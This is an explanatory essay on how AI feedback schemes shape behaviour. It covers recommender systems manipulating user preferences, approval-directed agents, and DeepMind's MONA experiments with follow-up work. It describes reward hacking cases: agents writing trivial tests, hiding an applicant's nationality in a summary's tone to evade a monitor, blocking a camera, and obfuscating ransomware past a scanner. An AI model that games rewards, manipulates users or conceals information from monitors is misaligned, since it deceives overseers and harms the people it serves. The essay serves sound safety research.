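Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want his AI system to recommend them. He gives each of these recommendations a reward of −100. But if he sees one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further one +100. If the system does nothing, he stays as he is and the reward is 0. The table shows what happens if the system can make three recommendations.

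| Whose preferences count | Recommending nothing | Three conspiracy theories | What the system learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Recommend nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Convert Bob |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Convert Bob |

The system has the strongest incentive to convert Bob when only his final judgment counts, because his original objection then carries no penalty. Even a single recommendation would be worthwhile. Showing Bob the outcome before he rates it would not help, because his satisfaction is sincere and he may already know exactly what the system did.

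The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him to start, and then loves it, so it isn't obvious that Bob's original preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence using the mathematics alone.

Always using the original preferences also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one, and will restore his beliefs if he starts to doubt them. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although writing poetry would make him miserable. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him writing, even after he comes to hate it.

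Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for whose preferences an AI system should serve:

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
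| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all future effects | Rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

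They conclude that every standard either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They use deliberately simple examples and assume that researchers know exactly how preferences respond to each action. Real developers would also have to estimate those responses, so the examples understate the difficulty.

Carroll and colleagues class ordinary RLHF as close to the standard that uses the person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Liang and colleagues consider the same rating early, because raters have not yet seen what the answer leads to. Both are right, since the assistant could already have influenced the rater by the time she gives an immediate rating, but she does not yet know the consequences. Hindsight simulation shows her the consequences but does not remove the assistant's influence.

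Later ratings therefore discourage some kinds of influence and reward others. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system judged over a longer period has a reason to avoid it. But a longer period can also give the system a reason to convert Bob. If it serves his preferences at each moment, it gains nothing by converting him over two recommendations, but it does gain over three. A longer period also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence.

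More realistic simulated users could make this problem easier to study but also easier to create. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender trained against a simulated user whose responses change with the user's history. Over ten rounds, the recommender earned more reward from the simulator than the systems it was compared with. This shows that it learned to score well on the simulator, which the paper calls a useful proxy and not an oracle. If a simulated user's tastes can change, a recommender can learn to change them. Some researchers would therefore keep outcomes out of the reward altogether.

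### What people would endorse on reflection

Another response is to ask what the person would endorse after thinking carefully with good information. Bob's gladness would not settle that question, because a better-informed Bob might reject the theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would roughly have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Carroll and colleagues treat it as an example of choosing one set of preferences as correct.

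Similar language appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses in training to describe the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. It describes acceptable forms of reliance on Claude as those "that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. Such reliance is fine, but not if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills.

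This sentence is about reliance, and the document does not make reflective endorsement the test of everything Claude does. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. They separately rule out deception and manipulation. They define deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if she understood what was happening, and manipulation as influencing someone through illegitimate means that bypass her rational agency. Under these rules, Claude should not trick Bob into believing a conspiracy theory, even if he might be grateful afterward.

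*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) recommends judging AI systems by outcomes where people can observe them, such as whether a business plan leads to a working business, rather than by users' immediate satisfaction. It also recommends anchoring AI systems to goals that people already endorse. This would help in Bob's case, but people may later be glad to have outgrown a goal they endorse today, as with Derek's ambition.

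*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) combines later endorsement with limits on influence. At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by her preferences at that time. The system must not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. It also must not make her factual beliefs less accurate on average. A system that converted Bob would pass the test of later endorsement, but it would break the rule on factual beliefs and probably the limits on influence.

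The proposal is more flexible than requiring every possible version of the person to approve, a rule Kanwal and Tran criticize because it would probably often recommend inaction. But they leave the most important choices open: how much dissatisfaction and influence to allow, how to measure a change in preferences, and what baseline to use. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, since a tutor is supposed to change what students care about. They also acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

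Reflective endorsement is also hard to estimate because it is hypothetical. In Liang and colleagues' study, real people saw an outcome and gave a rating, but nobody can observe what a user would think after ideal reflection. A developer must therefore decide which facts she would consider, how long she would think and whose arguments she would hear. A user who has an assistant write all her letters to her father might endorse this after learning that it saves her two hours a week, then change her mind after rereading the letters she used to write. If developers train a model to predict her reflective judgment and use its predictions as the reward, the assistant can exploit that model's errors too.

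Developers could at least test such predictions. They could tell users in advance about a kind of reliance and how it had changed other people, then ask whether the users would accept that change in themselves. Months later, after the same users had spent time without the assistant, developers could ask them again. If users approve both times, their approval is probably not just a product of the assistant's influence. Requiring approval both times would protect Bob, but it would also exclude the man who hated exercise until he tried it.

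## Training AI on judgments made before the outcome is known

Developers can have an overseer reward each action before its outcome occurs, so that an AI assistant can't increase its reward by using the action to influence the overseer. The overseer must then predict where each action will lead. This removes the incentive for some elaborate kinds of cheating, but the assistant also learns the overseer's mistakes about plans, including the rejection of good ones.

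### Asking what the overseer would approve

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, proposed an approval-directed agent. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to produce the best outcome, according to a goal its designers gave it.

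Christiano worried that designers would get an agent's goal slightly wrong. A capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, since a corrected agent would no longer pursue that goal. Arthur, an agent that takes the actions its overseer Hugh would rate most highly, has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding things. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, which Hugh can notice and correct.

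The drawback is that Arthur can't use knowledge that Hugh lacks. In chess, it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it knows better ones. Christiano later restated the design in *Abstract approval-direction*, where the agent picks the action its operator would consider best "upon reflection". Developers would have to decide what counts as reflection, as they would if they rewarded reflective endorsement.

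Hugh's ratings also have to show how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a needless detour 0.995, because it wastes only a few minutes, Arthur takes the detour. An overseer who can only approve or refuse cannot convey this difference.

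### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent needs at least two steps that work together, such as weakening a test and then passing it. A step is usually a natural unit, like one turn in a conversation.

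Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at step *i*, the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … (until the task ends),

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the agent to maximize only

*r*ᴵᵢ + *r*ᴬᵢ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, meaning her estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted, and all the foresight comes from the overseer.

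Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.1 for correct tests, plus the share of those tests that the program passes. If it writes easy tests, the program passes them all and the agent earns 1.1. If it writes thorough tests, the program passes 60 percent and the agent earns 0.7. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent therefore learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. If the overseer also gives some approval for thoroughness, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

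The overseer can take as long as she likes to evaluate an action. She can commission research or let the agent explain the action first, although explaining gives the agent more room to mislead her. But she must not base her approval on the action's outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved which states and rewards each kind of agent has an incentive to control. In their diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and an agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that counts toward its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the immediate state and, through it, every later state. All later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from then on. Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control these and the immediate state, but nothing later.

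The agent can therefore still gain by making the overseer think a useless action will help. The theorem also describes what the training rewards, which may differ from what the trained model does. A model may have acquired other goals earlier in training, or may take a harmful sequence of steps by accident because each one looks good.

How capable a MONA agent can become depends on the approval it is trained on. If that approval were based on perfect forecasts, the agent would learn the best possible behaviour. If it instead reflected how well a particular expert would do from each point onward, the agent would do at least as well as that expert, and sometimes better, because it could improve on the expert's choice at each step.

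### Easy tests and bad code

To test MONA, Farquhar and colleagues had a Google Gemini 1.5 Flash model solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and was rewarded according to the share of its own tests that the program passed. One problem asked whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers yes will pass.

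Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write tests like these, which were correct but trivial to satisfy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. Both agents received the same scores for the same behaviour, and both tried writing trivial tests during training. They differed only in whether the program's score could influence how the agent learned to write tests.

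The result held on average over ten training runs per method, but the setting was artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model learned.

In a second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning signaled nationality through the tone of its summaries and then made nearly perfect decisions. It called the loan small compared with a Welsh applicant's income, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant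 had very little left to spend. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it, probably because earlier training had made the model reluctant to mention it. The experiment is still good evidence that rewarding outcomes can teach an agent to pass itself hidden information.

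The third experiment was a simple game in which the agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents trained to look only one step ahead did not block it, while those trained to look far enough ahead did. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even then, a range of planning horizons was long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

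Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to make two agents collude. The agents experimented with collusion but did not settle on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. In the other settings, the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn. The experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent multi-step reward hacking, but not how often it would be needed.

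When the researchers calculated approval from the outcomes that followed an action, reward hacking returned, even though the agent was still trained one step at a time. The same could happen if an overseer asked traders in a prediction market how much reward a loan summary would lead to. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction.

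### Misleading steps and longer schemes

Hindsight simulation made assistants less likely to give false information about products. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would not have this effect, because a false claim can earn approval in a single step. They argue that using foresight feedback and finding other ways to catch misleading steps will still be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

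| Problem | Foresight feedback, one step at a time | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about a product | Rewarded if the rater believes it | Penalized if the outcome exposes it |
| Easy tests that make bad code look good | No reward for setting this up | Rewarded if the rater sees only that the code passed |
| A harmful step that looks useful | Rewarded | Penalized if the harm appears in time |
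| A useful step that looks pointless | Not rewarded | Rewarded if the benefit appears in time |
| Gradually changing what a person wants | Not rewarded, unless the overseer counts the person's later approval | Rewarded if the person ends up pleased |

The last row applies to Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. He objects to the first recommendation, so an agent trained one step at a time would not try to convert him. But if the overseer bases her approval partly on how much she expects Bob to like later recommendations, the agent learns to convert him. Foresight feedback protects Bob only if the overseer judges whether a step is good for him rather than how he will eventually rate it.

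Farquhar and colleagues expect single steps to be easier to check because they give an agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation. Over many steps, an agent can also create situations that no human has seen. In the test-writing experiment, an agent could cheat in one step by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Anyone who read the program would notice this, but an agent that hides nationality in the tone of a summary is much harder to catch.

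The argument depends on the size of each step. Sending an email is one step, but the email could contain a 40-page contract. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that the steps could have to be very short for a strongly superhuman agent.

People are also unreliable at checking single steps. Even with the best of the approval screens described earlier, they approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. Ratings for training should be easier to get right, since nobody is waiting for the agent to finish a job and several people can examine the same action. But approving a misleading step is worse in training than in use, because the agent learns from the reward to repeat it.

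### Does the forecast bring the danger back?

In 2020, before MONA existed, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that training an agent one step at a time does little for safety in itself. Suppose the overseer gives action *a* in state *s* an approval of *M*(*s*, *a*). Now train another agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* × (the highest approval available in the next state).

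This agent also counts later rewards. If it acts optimally from the next state on, these rewards add back exactly the amount subtracted, so the total value of the action is *M*(*s*, *a*). Both agents therefore have the same optimal behaviour. If *M* rewards dangerous plans, a short-sighted agent will learn them too.

Ngo also argued that an overseer can't train a highly capable agent without predicting its later steps, and that these predictions could influence her. His example is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The propaganda persuades her, and she rewards the paragraph that leads to it. If her predictions are too vague to include the propaganda, they may also be too vague for her to judge whether the novel will be any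 good.

One answer is that people can judge an action by more than its expected results. If an agent that collects berries starts seizing other people's land, its overseer can disapprove of that step no matter how many berries it would bring. If the agent were rewarded only for berries, a small omission by the designer could make seizing the land the best plan. Ngo responded that a designer who can spot the problem can just as well penalize it in an ordinary reward. The dispute is therefore about whether people make less dangerous mistakes when they judge steps than when they judge results.

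The test-writing experiment supports MONA on a narrower point, since training one step at a time produced better programs from the same imperfect scores. This does not contradict Ngo's equivalence, because the equivalence requires changing the rewards. But the overseer checked only whether the tests were correct and did not try to predict the program that would follow. The experiment therefore doesn't address Ngo's worry about overseers who have to foresee a long plan in detail.

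### Moves that look like mistakes

In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts thought its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance.

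AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. For most tasks, however, the reward is only a rough measure of what people want. A baffling plan that earns a high reward may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and people may be unable to tell which. Training with MONA avoids such exploits, but it means giving up such discoveries too.

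Overseers with status quo bias would also reject plans they could understand, and training could magnify the bias. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and an unfamiliar one is worth 7, but the overseer takes 3 points off anything unfamiliar. The unfamiliar action gets an approval score of 4, so a fully trained agent will choose the familiar one every time, whereas the same bias in an election would shift only some votes.

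In the camera game, the agent could learn the task even from quite inaccurate forecasts. But the researchers had made the forecasts inaccurate by adding random errors, which partly cancel out over many ratings. If overseers consistently mark down unfamiliar actions, collecting more ratings will not remove that bias.

Overseers of AI systems would not necessarily be too cautious. In the experiments described earlier, people trusted flawed everyday plans as readily as sound ones, and expert reviewers overrated AI research ideas. An agent trained on those reviewers' first impressions might have learned to write exciting proposals. An overseer could also be too strict with a plan that changes her own routine and too lenient with one in a field she doesn't know.

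### Plans made to pass inspection

Also in 2014, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described how a search for attractive plans could go wrong. In his thought experiment, a malicious AI designs possible futures, and people inspect them and choose one. The AI can't lie about how to bring a future about. But a future contains far more detail than anyone can inspect, so the AI can design a "siren world", which looks irresistible in the parts people inspect but is terrible everywhere else.

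Armstrong then considered a case with no malicious designer. If people search through enough possible futures and pick the one that looks best on inspection, they will tend to pick one that is exceptionally good at passing inspections. He called this a marketing world. People in a truly good future would spend little effort on appearing happy to an outside observer, so that future would probably not rank first. This is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, in which the qualities that win approval differ from the qualities that make a plan good.

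His remedy was to search less hard, for example by taking the first acceptable plan. Suppose that out of a million plans, 1,000 would pass an overseer's inspection, and the ten highest-scoring of these are misleading. She is certain to get a misleading plan if she takes the top-scoring one, but the risk is 1 percent if she picks at random from the 1,000.

Critics replied that this assumes misleading plans are rare among the acceptable ones. If 500 of the 1,000 were misleading, a random choice would pick a misleading plan half the time. Armstrong thought they would be rare because a plan must meet very specific conditions to look much better than it is. That is plausible for plans that nobody designed to pass inspection, but an agent trained on approval has had a lot of practice producing plans that pass, so even the first acceptable plan it offers may be misleading.

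Hindsight simulation would not solve the problem either, because Armstrong's inspectors look at the future itself, not just at a proposal for it. MONA at least gives an agent no reason to build an attractive illusion over many steps. But if a single step consists of submitting a long plan, the agent can still fill that plan with whatever the overseer likes to see, whereas shorter steps leave less hidden from the overseer.

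### When refusing too much is the cheaper mistake

Whether MONA's caution is worthwhile depends largely on whether people can undo a bad plan. Suppose a good plan gains 10 points, while a bad plan loses 2 points if its effects can be reversed and 200 if they can't. An overseer reviews 100 plans, 80 good and 20 bad. A lenient overseer refuses 4 good plans and approves 10 bad ones, while a strict overseer refuses 32 good plans and approves 2 bad ones.

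| | Gains missed by refusing good plans | Harm from bad plans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, reversible plans | 4 × 10 = 40 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 60 |
| Strict, reversible plans | 32 × 10 = 320 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 324 |
| Lenient, irreversible plans | 4 × 10 = 40 | 10 × 200 = 2,000 | 2,040 |
| Strict, irreversible plans | 32 × 10 = 320 | 2 × 200 = 400 | 720 |

Being strict loses more than five times as many points as being lenient when the plans are reversible, and about a third as many when they are not. It means refusing 28 more good plans, which loses 280 points, to stop 8 more bad ones. So being strict is better only if a bad plan loses more than 280 / 8 = 35 points.

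For a single plan, the overseer should approve if the expected gain is greater than the expected harm. With these figures, a reversible plan needs a 17 percent chance of being good, while an irreversible one needs more than 95 percent. Approving a reversible plan also lets her see the result and judge similar plans better next time, an advantage not included in the table. Trial periods have the same advantage.

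She may be wrong about which plans are reversible. Davidov, for example, thought his agent would delete only temporary files. If some bad plans that look reversible actually lose 200 points, being lenient with plans that look reversible is still better than being strict until more than one in six of the bad ones lose that much. Refusals can also be irreversible, as when a patient turns down a treatment that works only at an early stage. The missed gain may then be far more than 10 points, and being strict could be the worse mistake.

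The comparison suggests using foresight feedback for actions such as deleting records or sending money, and outcome feedback for work that is easy to check and undo. Developers would have to watch for individually harmless steps that add up to something irreversible. Farquhar and colleagues similarly suggested MONA for special cases in which developers can't tolerate even rare failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and recommended better monitoring first.

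They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalize the agent for each detection, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless the overseer considered it useful.

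### Later tests and current practice

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the camera game to test approval that comes from an imperfect model. Heath's reanalysis of the original data found that ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5 percent of games, while the MONA agent, which received perfect approval, never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath replaced the perfect approval with predictions from two trained models, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of games.

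Most of the time, then, Heath's agent failed at the task. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to learn a more complicated trick, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and might have improved or started cheating with more training. Heath's models also learned from examples of cheating. But MONA is mainly meant to prevent schemes that nobody can recognize, and overseers will not have examples of those.

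Other recent work on training agents relies more on outcomes. *ProCredit* (2026) checks how much of a task is complete after each step and rewards the agent for progress. It completed more tasks than the methods it was compared with on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) waits until an attempt is over, finds the actions that made it fail and corrects only those. This beat giving feedback at every turn by up to 13.6 percentage points on average, and each training step took less than half as long. Training on what happened evidently makes agents more capable, but neither result shows whether the agents would cheat if the final check were flawed, as it was in the test-writing experiment.

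*Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a third method, similar to MONA, in which an agent predicts its own chance of success at each step and receives that prediction as part of its reward. To discourage overconfidence, the training penalizes the squared difference between the agent's predictions and what happened. If it predicts a 90 percent chance of success, for example, the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81 if it fails and 0.1² = 0.01 if it succeeds. The paper argues that accurate predictions reduce the risk of reward hacking, since they should stop the agent from earning rewards through unfounded optimism. But an agent that has written easy tests can accurately predict that its program will pass them, and would earn a high reward. Under MONA, the prediction must come from an overseer, who considers whether the tests are any good.

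Rewarding single steps can also go wrong if the overseer doesn't look far enough ahead. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) warns that rewards for individual replies encourage a chatbot to stay agreeable and keep the conversation going, even when the user is under growing stress. Under MONA, the overseer is supposed to consider the user's future when rating each reply. But if she rates only how pleasant the reply is, both the training and her ratings will ignore its later effects on the user.

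Google DeepMind (2025) presents MONA as part of its research on keeping AI systems' long-term planning understandable to people. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains released models with MONA. Ordinary RLHF for chatbots is close to MONA, since people rate one reply at a time without seeing the consequences. Some developers reward individual steps of reasoning, but this differs from MONA if the training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The test-writing agent also received a separate score for its tests, but ordinary reinforcement learning still taught it to make them easy.
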